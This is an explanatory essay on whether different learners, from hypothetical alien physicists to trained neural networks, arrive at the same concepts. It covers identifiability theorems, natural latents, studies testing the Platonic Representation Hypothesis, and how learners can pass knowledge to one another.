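A porpoise physicist whose theory describes the world in terms of flows might have no word for "electron" and still have the concept, if we could calculate what we know about electrons from her theory. Human physicists already have theories that look different but translate into one another completely.

### One spring, two theories

Suppose a 2-kilogram weight slides back and forth on a spring without friction. In Newton's formulation of mechanics, a physicist tracks the weight's position and velocity. When the weight is x metres from its rest position, this spring exerts a force of −2x newtons, and dividing the force by the mass gives the acceleration.

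In Hamilton's formulation, she doesn't need the idea of force. She tracks position x and momentum p, and starts from the total energy, which here is H = p²/4 + x². Position changes at the rate at which H grows with p, which is p/2. Momentum changes at minus the rate at which H grows with x, which is −2x.

If the weight is 3 centimetres out and moving outwards at 4 centimetres a second, both methods put it 4.99 centimetres out one second later. Their other predictions all match too, because momentum is mass times velocity. A third physicist might instead record that the size of the weight's swing is 5 centimetres and that its phase, the angle it has reached in its cycle, is 37 degrees. The size of the swing never changes, and the phase grows by 57 degrees a second. She can calculate the position by multiplying the size of the swing by the sine of the phase.

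Simple learned models have the same freedom. In one common design, a language model turns the text so far into a list of hidden numbers and has a fixed list of numbers for each word. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists place by place and adds up the results. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the text gives (2, 1), and the lists for "cat", "dog" and "fish" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

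If we rotate every list by a quarter turn, the text becomes (−1, 2), "cat" becomes (0, 1), "dog" becomes (−1, 0), and "fish" stays at (0, 0). The scores are still 2, 1 and 0. Rotation leaves the scores unchanged for any text and any angle, so nobody could discover it from the model's predictions.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made this kind of freedom famous as the underdetermination of theory by data, the idea that different theories can fit all possible observations equally well. In a 1975 paper, he imagined swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics book. The new book contradicts the old one but predicts the same observations. Quine proposed counting the two as one theory, because rewording turns one into the other. But he also believed that our best account of the world has rivals that fit the same observations, and that we could see no way to reconcile them with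 it by rewording.

### Which translations count?

Whether two learners have the same concepts therefore depends on which translations we allow between their internal variables. The two sets of variables count as the same if, in every situation the learners meet, one allowed translation computes the first set from the second and another computes the second from the first.

Even a model and its rotated copy have different concepts if we allow no translation and require the numbers themselves to match, but almost everything matches if we allow every translation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this excess of matches with language models and a simple algorithm for finishing sentences. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm uses the order of the names to identify Juana as the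 recipient.

The researchers trained a separate neural network to translate between a model's hidden state and the algorithm's one internal variable. To test the translation, they replaced the part of the hidden state that was supposed to hold the variable with the same part of another sentence's hidden state, then checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm's would. With a powerful enough translator, the test succeeded 100% of the time, even on untrained models with random weights. An untrained model still turns different sentences into different hidden states, so the translator can compute the variable from them itself.

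When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, which multiply the hidden numbers by constants and add them up, they got a nearly perfect match only with a fully trained model. Restricting the translations therefore makes the test informative, but it can also exclude translations we want to allow. The third physicist needs a sine to calculate position from swing and phase, so with a linear test we would conclude that she doesn't have the concept of position.

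One solution is to test the translation on new cases. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to Sutter and colleagues that a matching algorithm should also explain how the network behaves on new versions of its task. The physicist's sine passes this test because it works for every swing of the weight. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't guarantee a translation will work on new inputs.

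Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers who compare models should state which changes they count as only changes of description. The more changes they allow, the fewer properties count as shared. Suppose a model represents two texts as the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If we double the second number in every text's vector and halve it in every word's vector, the model's predictions stay the same, but the angle becomes 63 degrees. The angle therefore can't be part of what the model knows about the texts. By this reasoning, we have to allow at least the changes that leave a model's output the same.

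### When equal predictions fix the hidden numbers

For models of this design, we often need to allow only for linear differences. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that two such models with identical predictions must have linearly related hidden numbers.

The proof uses the logarithms of ratios between probabilities. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio of 67% to 9% is 2, and that of 24% to 9% is 1, which are the two hidden numbers. Another model with the same predictions has the same logarithms. In that model, each logarithm is a sum of the hidden numbers multiplied by constants that don't depend on the text. With two such equations, we can solve for two hidden numbers. Both models' hidden numbers are therefore linear functions of the same logarithms, so each model's hidden numbers are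 linear functions of the other's.

The equations have a solution only if the words are varied enough, a condition called diversity. If the second number for every word were zero, the model's second hidden number would never affect a prediction, and the model could store anything there. A model with M hidden numbers needs at least M + 1 words, and its texts must also vary enough. GPT-2, an early language model, has more than enough words, with about 50,000 words and word pieces and around a thousand hidden numbers.

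Theorems of this kind are called identifiability results. This one covers only the values in the last hidden layer, and only for models that have the same design and the same number of those values. It may not apply to an alien brain, which might arrive at its probabilities in a very different way.

The theorem also requires exactly equal predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal ones are not enough. Suppose two models are both 99.99% sure that a photograph shows a truck, but one considers a car the next most likely answer and the other a horse. Their predictions still nearly match, because all the other answers share the remaining 0.01%. But the models' hidden numbers depend on the logarithms of those tiny probabilities, so they can be completely different.

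Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models like this and made them more and more confident. The relative entropy between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the correlation between their hidden numbers stayed at about 0.001, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Solomonoff's theorem also limits relative entropy, so even learners built to this design could come to make the same predictions without having similar hidden numbers.

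They also trained two real image classifiers that did equally well on a test. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence because the two classifiers' predictions weren't nearly equal (the relative entropy between them was about 1.1).

A stricter measure of distance, based on the logarithms themselves, does provide a guarantee. If two models with M hidden numbers are within ε of each other by this measure, their hidden numbers differ by at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. The guarantee is therefore useful only if ε is below 0.25 for models with two hidden numbers, or below 0.0005 for models with a thousand.

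### Coins decided the night before

Learners can also disagree about hidden events. Suppose one learner believes that a daily coin toss is random, and another believes that a demon picks each result at random the night before. Both give every toss a 50% chance of heads. But the second learner's model has a hidden state, the demon's choice, which nobody could calculate from anything in the first learner's model.

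Removing unnecessary parts from two learners' models doesn't guarantee that they use the same concepts. We can't merge the demon's two choices into one state, because they lead to different results. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies models that take in actions and produce observations, and reports an earlier proof that their smallest versions needn't match. He shows that they still needn't match when small errors are allowed.

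The smallest versions do match if we consider only predictive models, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. This requirement excludes the demon, because today's result doesn't determine tomorrow's choice. The smallest linear models also match, up to a linear translation.

Cifuentes proves that if two linear models of finite size behave nearly alike, the mismatch between their smallest versions is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. He has a similar result for predictive models, provided the states a learner might believe it is in are different enough to tell apart. But a real learner's model is rarely the smallest possible.

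### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a learner can be sure that others share one of its concepts without knowing how their models work. Suppose Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or "latents". A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
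- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either observation alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. But we can work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

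For example, a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads a third of the time and one that does so two thirds of the time. Eight machines stamp the coins, four for each kind. X₁ is the first 100 tosses of a coin and X₂ is the next 100. Alice's latent is the kind of coin, and Bob's is the machine that stamped it.

Alice's latent meets the mediation condition exactly, because once we know the kind of coin, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other. It nearly meets the redundancy condition, because 100 tosses leave little doubt about the kind of coin. Measured by entropy, that doubt averages about 0.0012 bits, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair toss and 0 for something certain.

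When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent once we know Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's redundancy error for each batch. Here that limit is 0 + 0.0012 + 0.0012, or about 0.0025 bits. With batches of only 10 tosses, each batch would leave 0.46 bits of uncertainty, and the limit would be 0.91 bits out of a possible 1. The theorem would then guarantee almost nothing, even though the machine still determines the kind.

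The translation goes only one way, because the machine can't be worked out from the kind of coin. If Bob's latent were also natural, each latent would determine the other, and by our definition they would be the same concept.

Wentworth and Lorell use a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's chance of heads leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 6% or so of coins within three percentage points of fair, whose majority is close to a toss-up. The average error can therefore be small even when prediction fails completely in a few cases.

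The error also depends on how we group the observations. If we treat 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as separate observations, we can't learn much about the bias from any one roll, but if we group them into two batches of 500, both batches give nearly the same estimate.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. His latent would then determine Alice's only if she could work hers out from X₁. He could also use X₂, so she must be able to work out her latent from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

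This proof also shows how little the theorem requires of a translation. Bob's latent determines Alice's even if he has memorised 100 tosses without noticing that the coin favours heads. The theorem doesn't limit how hard it may be to calculate one latent from the other. If Bob's latent were the product of two large primes and Alice's were the smaller prime, his would determine hers, but he would have to factor the product to find it.

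### How many concepts are like temperature?

The best examples of natural latents come from physics. We can learn the temperature of a well-stirred cup of tea from any spoonful, and once we know it, the molecules in one spoonful give us almost no information about those in another. Many everyday concepts seem similar. For example, a leaf from either side of an oak is enough to identify the tree.

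Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have largely worked out what a word could mean. They also cite evidence that AI systems share concepts with people and with one another. They suggest that a natural latent would suit any learner with limited room for information, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for everything two observations share.

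*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people on different continents independently came up with similar concepts. This is good evidence that the world makes some concepts more likely than others to develop, at least in creatures with brains like ours.

Often there is no natural latent. In the survey of ponds, snails and weed usually occurred together, but each sometimes occurred without the other. No variable that we could work out from either one alone would explain the connection. One observer might treat the snails as the underlying variable and another the weed, even though knowing whether a pond has snails leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the weed. Many connections in medicine and economics are also partial, such as the one between income and health.

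Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same two observations. People usually divide it by place and time, but a physicist can describe a cloud of particles by its centre and each particle's distance from that centre, so that each number depends on the whole cloud. Defenders of shared concepts can reply that physical influences are local, so any creature's senses will give it information about one small region at a time. This seems right for creatures roughly our size, but two creatures of very different sizes might disagree about what counts as a small region.

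Concepts also change as people learn more. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* gives this as a reason to doubt that concepts exist in the world with fixed boundaries. Jade, for example, turned out in the 19th century to be two different minerals. People once counted whales as fish, which is a sensible way to group animals by where they live but misleading about how they breathe. Grouping whales with fish and grouping them with mammals might both be natural latents, but for different observations, and a learner with little memory would keep the grouping that suited its goals.

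Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use their conditions to find concepts that will last. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and has a natural latent for them, then any new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connection between them must contain that latent in some form. This would explain why general relativity had to preserve so much of Newton's theory of gravity. It would also give us some reason to expect a porpoise physicist to have the concept of temperature, but much less reason to expect her to have anything like our concept of a recession.

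Even a perfect translation may not show that two learners mean the same thing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in bad light, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". Landau and Keren think what the state means depends partly on what the rest of the system uses it for.

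The two species that observed the star illustrate the problem. Once species A has its light sensor and electromagnet, we can compute what it feels from what species B sees, and vice versa. But if A has never heard of the star and uses its magnetic sense only to find its way home, A seems unlikely to have the concept of a bright star.

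## Do trained AI systems converge on the same representations?

Researchers can read every number that a trained neural network calculates, and they have used these numbers to compare hundreds of pairs of networks. Many of them think that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get better, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. If this is right, and nothing else explains it, it is some of the best evidence we have that different learners end up with the same concepts.

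### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims that as neural networks improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner would work out what casts them.

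They also suggested why this might happen. One reason, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reports, is that every new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that does many tasks. Grimm and colleagues' result about agents with many purposes follows a similar logic. Another reason is that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks more so.

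Their best-known test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. One network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each caption. The numbers in the two lists mean different things, so we can't compare them directly, but we can compare which items each network places close together.

Suppose there are only five items, and each network gives each item a single number.

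| | Dog | Wolf | Sheep | Tractor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Two nearest neighbours | wolf, sheep | dog, sheep | wolf, dog | car, sheep | tractor, sheep |
| Language network | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Two nearest neighbours | wolf, sheep | dog, sheep | tractor, dog | sheep, car | tractor, sheep |
| Neighbours in common | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The networks share nine neighbours out of ten, so their neighbour overlap is 90%. They differ only on the sheep, which the language network puts next to the tractor, perhaps because people mention both when they write about farms. However, two unrelated networks would score 50% on average here, because each item has only four possible neighbours and we count two of them. In the real test, researchers usually count the ten nearest of 1,023 other items, so unrelated networks would score about 1%.

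Huh and colleagues compared language models with image networks using pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that an image network also represented as similar. This result is surprising if the networks have nothing in common except the world they represent.

### Similarity by chance

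Neighbour overlap doesn't measure distances. If the tractor and the car were 90 units further from the animals in the image network, every item would keep the same two neighbours and the overlap would still be 90%.

Another popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), does depend on distances. It compares the full table of similarities between items in one network with the corresponding table in the other, giving a score from 0 to 1. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two rows of numbers. In the example it is 0.83, and moving the tractor and the car lowers it to 0.67. Huh and colleagues saw only "a very weak trend" with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

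Even the trends that researchers do find with CKA may be partly an illusion, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks score higher for two reasons unrelated to the world. First, they use longer lists of numbers, and long lists look similar by chance when few items are compared. For example, two unrelated networks that each spread 1,024 items over about 200 effective dimensions have an average CKA of about 0.20, which rises to 0.39 with 400 dimensions. Second, a network calculates its numbers in layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A deeper network has more pairs of layers to compare, and so more chances of a high score.

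To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the highest score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that unrelated items would exceed at most 5% of the time:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the observed score is below the threshold

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure, based on distances, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to which, but not on how everything is arranged overall. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

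Bangachev and colleagues suggest why networks' representations might match on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, a network represents a thing roughly as a sum of its attributes, such as being furry or having wheels. Networks mostly assign a thing the same attributes but weight them differently. Whether two things are neighbours then depends almost entirely on how many attributes they share, while the exact distance between them also depends on the weights.

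### Can the correction create the result?

Calibration can reverse a trend as well as remove a false one. Suppose a small model has a raw similarity score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, and a large model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model scores higher before calibration but lower after it.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that something like this may explain the missing trend. The threshold for the highest score depends on whichever pair of layers would look most similar by chance, which may not be the pair that produced that score. So one layer with many effective dimensions can make a large model lose most of its score. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is about 1% for every layer of every network.

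The study tested four families of language models and measured how consistently the score rose with model size. A value of 1 means a larger model always scored higher, and −1 means it always scored lower.

| Family | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

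This seems right, but their results also make the positive evidence look more fragile. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the lists of numbers before comparing networks. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Two of the four families also had only three model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The hypothesis is about what happens as models improve, but these language models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

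The measured overlap also depends on the number of items. With 256 pictures, a typical vision model and language model shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384 pictures, they shared 0.85%. An earlier paper, *Back into Plato's Cave*, had taken a similar drop as a sign that networks share only a coarse picture of the world. Shi and colleagues reply that the larger set is a harder test. Among 256 pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours might be any ten animals, but among 16,384 they might be ten other dogs in the same pose. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed roughly stable. Unrelated networks would also share some neighbours by chance. The 9.1% overlap is a little over twice the chance level for 256 pictures, and the 0.85% overlap is about 14 times the chance level for 16,384, so the networks agree on some fine distinctions,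 though only a small minority of them.

### Links without distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the difference they found could come from the measures' scope or from their use of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two with a global measure that ignores distances.

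They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the five-item example, the image network's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to sheep, sheep to tractor, and tractor to car. The language network's tree differs only in linking sheep to dog instead of wolf, so the two trees share three of their four links.

In the same kind of test on 204 pairs of networks, the overlap between trees after calibration generally rose with model size. All the pairs shared more links than chance would produce. You et al. concluded that relationships converge both locally and globally, but distances converge much more weakly.

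To test distances, they gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the two networks disagreed about its length. In a fairly strict version, a length that differed by 10% earned 39% of full credit. Neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original level and tree overlap to 35%. In a stricter version, a 10% difference earned almost nothing, and both overlaps fell to about 6%. Any two imperfect networks would do badly on such a strict test. The trend with model size also flattened as the test got stricter. This is more informative than the low scores, because a stricter test could have lowered every score without changing the trend.

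However, the tree is a less global measure than it looks. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links that two networks shared. The rest join one cluster to another, as the link between the sheep and the tractor does in the image network. Networks shared more of these links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of them.

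### What untrained networks have in common

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if networks are alike because they have learned about the same world. They gave 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models and to untrained copies with random weights. The average similarity between networks, measured by CKA, was 0.864 for the untrained copies and 0.612 for the trained models.

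These scores are uncalibrated, so some of the similarity is probably due to chance. But neighbour overlap gave the same result, with 59% for untrained networks and 44% for trained ones, where chance would give less than 1%. Untrained networks must therefore respond to real features of the questions. The four sets of questions differ in format and length, and a random network can separate long inputs from short ones without understanding their content.

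So a high score doesn't show that two networks have learned the same things, and a lower score after training doesn't show that they have less in common that matters. Untrained networks might agree because they all sort the questions by length, while trained networks might agree somewhat less because they sort them by meaning, in slightly different ways. To check this, we could measure how similar each trained network is to its own untrained copy. That score should be low if training replaces one kind of similarity with another.

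Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers into two stages. The second stage begins at the first layer from which a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models read the questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The drop is large, and the gap exceeded 0.4 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. But the late layers also prepare the next piece of text, and the models divide text into pieces differently, so two models could reason in the same way and still have different late layers. The dividing line is also only a rough guide to where reasoning starts.

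In subjects such as science, models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong than on questions that most got right. This is harder to explain if networks become alike by getting things right. Usama and Chang suggest that a model that can't solve a problem spreads its attention evenly over the question, which makes all models look the same. Mathematics was the exception, with models more alike on easy problems (a CKA of 0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). They think this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. This resembles Minsky's argument that nothing close to counting is as simple as counting. However, Usama and Chang came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and nobody has yet tested it on another subject, such as formal logic.

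### Networks that predict what happens next

Most of these networks learned from still pictures or text. A world model predicts what a robot or simulated agent will see after it acts, so it has to learn how the surroundings change. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and moving a rope. Each model had a ready-made vision network, whose weights stayed fixed, and a predictor that learned from its output. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed. Most were transformers, the design that language models also use, and one was ResNet, an older convolutional network.

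Li and colleagues measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with that of the model that planned best. Over ten rounds of training, most predictors with transformer vision became more similar to that model. The first round usually lowered the overlap and later rounds raised it again, so the similarity didn't come only from their vision networks being alike at the start. The predictor with ResNet vision remained the least similar, and the gap showed no clear sign of narrowing. When training continued for up to 50 rounds, the overlap no longer rose steadily for any predictor.

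Models that do a task about equally well can represent it differently, even when they learn from the same data with the same objective. In the maze, the ResNet model succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer models, which managed 72% to 74%, but its representation was still the odd one out. On the other four tasks the ResNet model was worse, which could explain why its representations differed there. On two of them it succeeded 30% of the time or less, while the best model succeeded at least 90% of the time.

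Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter in between. In the maze, the combined models succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. On a harder task, in which the agent had to get past a wall, two pairings succeeded more than 60% of the time, but two others almost never did. High neighbour overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that one network can use another's representations.

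### Do networks find the same laws?

Placing wolves near dogs is a long way from having the same physics. Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing scientific knowledge.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network on standard mechanics problems, starting each copy from different random weights. The network's design let it learn either a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian theory. For a mass on a spring, a Hamiltonian theory tracks position and momentum. A Lagrangian theory starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy, which for the spring is v² − x², where v is the velocity and x is the position.

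When the training data covered only a few simple systems, the copies could learn different theories. As the data covered more systems, their theories tended to converge, although they sometimes formed separate groups. The theories also shifted from Hamiltonian towards Lagrangian as the systems became more complex. Peirce expected human investigators' results to converge in roughly this way as evidence accumulates. But the copies were nearly identical. They had the same training data and the same design, which had a built-in assumption that a single energy-like quantity governs motion, so it is perhaps more surprising that their theories still sometimes differed.

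Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they recovered looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

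The network seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that work for orbits. Those shortcuts were enough for its task, because predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them. The method could miss knowledge that the network has but doesn't use after so little extra training. Still, the study is a clear reason not to infer shared laws from shared predictions. Two such networks might make the same predictions for every orbit, and might even represent the same orbits as neighbours, without either containing anything like gravity.

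### Relatives, not strangers

The networks in these studies have much in common besides the world they learned about. Nearly all are transformers, and all of them learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Most of the language models learned from overlapping collections of internet text. The image networks learned from photographs that people chose to take, often with captions that people wrote. If an image network and a language model both put dogs near wolves, they may both have learned to do so from the way people photograph and describe animals.

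Some evidence suggests that this matters a lot. According to Usama and Chang, experiments by Zeyu Li, Emily Wenger and others showed that overlap in data and tasks makes networks more similar. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. Their explanation is that a network's representation of a word is less noisy if the word appeared more often in its training data. That may be true, but a word's frequency depends on what people write about, so networks' representations are most similar for the things people discuss most.

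The agreement among these networks is weak evidence about aliens. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that all capable learners converge and that only learners trained on human data do. If the observed similarity has a probability of 95% under the first view and 80% under the second, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first view from 50% to only 54%. These numbers are guesses, but any reasonable ones will also produce a small increase, because both views predict that these networks will be alike.

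Brains are a more independent comparison, since they are not transformers. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people who were reading, listening or watching. Most of these studies fitted a linear formula to predict brain activity from a model's internal numbers. Several found that larger models predicted it better, and the reviewers think the evidence supports convergence. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. Another found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Brains also aren't fully independent of the models, because the models learned from text that people wrote.

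A better test would vary the world and the learner separately. Researchers could simulate two worlds with different laws, such as gravity that weakens with the square of distance in one and with the cube in the other. In each world they could train transformers and a very different learner, such as a program that improves by random mutation and selection, without showing either any human text. If different learners in the same world developed more similar representations than learners of the same kind in different worlds, the world would be the likely cause of the similarity. The opposite result would suggest that the similarity comes mostly from the learners' design.

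The learners should also differ in their senses and goals. One might receive only the planets' brightness and another only their positions, and one might have to predict eclipses while another had to land a probe. The studies so far have varied one or two of these things at a time. In the test on world models, changing only the design of the vision network made one predictor unlike the rest. Researchers would also need to include untrained copies and shuffled data as controls, and to check any match between two learners on new cases, as Vafa and colleagues did by asking about forces.

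## Can learners that differ pass on what they know?

The farmer and the fisheries officer can help each other without having learned the same things. The farmer knows when wheat rust will spread, the officer knows when the mayflies will hatch, and each can tell the other the date. Learners can therefore be interoperable without having converged. Ten species that had each discovered a different tenth of science could all learn the rest from one another, provided they could communicate and use what they were told.

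### One translator, many theories

Suppose aliens have written a theory as a program for machine V. A learner with machine U can run it by first loading a translator, a program that makes U imitate V. The translator's length is the translation constant. The learner needs the translator only once, so the average number of bits it needs per theory, including the translator, falls as it receives more theories. For example, if the translator were 200,000 bits long and each theory 5,000, the average would be 205,000 bits for one theory and 7,000 for a hundred.

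| Theories received | Total bits | Bits per theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205,000 | 205,000 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,200,000 | 5,200 |

If the learner's own programs for the same theories would take 6,000 bits each, the translated versions are shorter in total once the learner has received more than 200 theories.

The learner saves far more by not having to search. To find a 6,000-bit theory by trying programs in order of length, it would need to try about 10^1,800 of them. Reading a finished theory takes only a few thousand steps, and the learner can then test it on its own data. Real scientists don't search this naively, but students still learn in a year what took mathematicians centuries. An ideal Solomonoff learner would gain nothing from hearing a theory, because it already gives some weight to every program. It could learn only from the data behind the theory.

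If neither side knows the other's code, the learner on U has only a 5,000-bit message that could mean anything. A 5,000-bit list of which bits to flip can turn the message into any other string of the same length, and this list is far shorter than the real translator, which takes 200,000 bits. But for 1,000 messages such a list takes 5 million bits, while the real translator still takes 200,000. So with a large enough library of alien theories, the learner could in principle recognise the real translator, because it is short and turns all of them into programs that predict well. The learner couldn't find it by trying every program of up to 200,000 bits, so it would need clues.

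Communicators without a common language can sometimes achieve a goal by trial and error. Suppose a visitor wants to print a page on a printer that obeys one of 1,000 command languages. She can try each language until the page comes out. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) describes research on communicators who achieve goals this way. The method requires a "sufficiently helpful" partner, which rules out a printer that locks itself after three wrong commands, and the visitor has to be able to tell whether she has succeeded. She can print her page without learning anything else the printer's makers know.

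### Agreeing through conversation

Learners who do share a language can also pass on what they know by comparing opinions. In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

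Suppose a ball is in one of nine numbered boxes, all equally likely, and is really in box 1. Alice has learned whether it is in boxes 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob has learned whether it is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows which question the other has answered, but not the answer. They discuss the probability that the ball is in box 3 or box 4.

1. Alice knows that the ball is in 1–3, so she says one third.
2. Bob knows that it is in 1–4, so he says one half.
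3. Alice now knows that Bob's answer was 1–4, but this doesn't change her estimate, and she says one third again.
4. Bob realises that if the ball were in box 4, Alice would have known it by now and said 100%. He rules out box 4 and also says one third.

Neither of them mentioned any evidence, but Bob has learned something from Alice's numbers. For the general proof, suppose their opinions are common knowledge. We can group all the situations that their common knowledge leaves open by what Alice would know. Her probability is the same number p in every group, so the average over all the situations is p. If we group them by what Bob would know instead, the average is his number, q. Both are averages over the same situations with the same prior weights, so p equals q.

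Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation takes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people who keep announcing their estimates can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Each new estimate takes the previous one into account, and its average squared error is lower by the average squared gap between the two. If the gap is more than 0.1 at least 10% of the time, each message reduces the average squared error by at least 0.001. That error starts at 1 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times.

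The limit is the same whether the two people know a hundred facts or a trillion, and it has the same form if each message is only two bits long. Aaronson notes that if the answer to a question depends on everything both of them know, actually working it out could take about as many bits as their knowledge contains.

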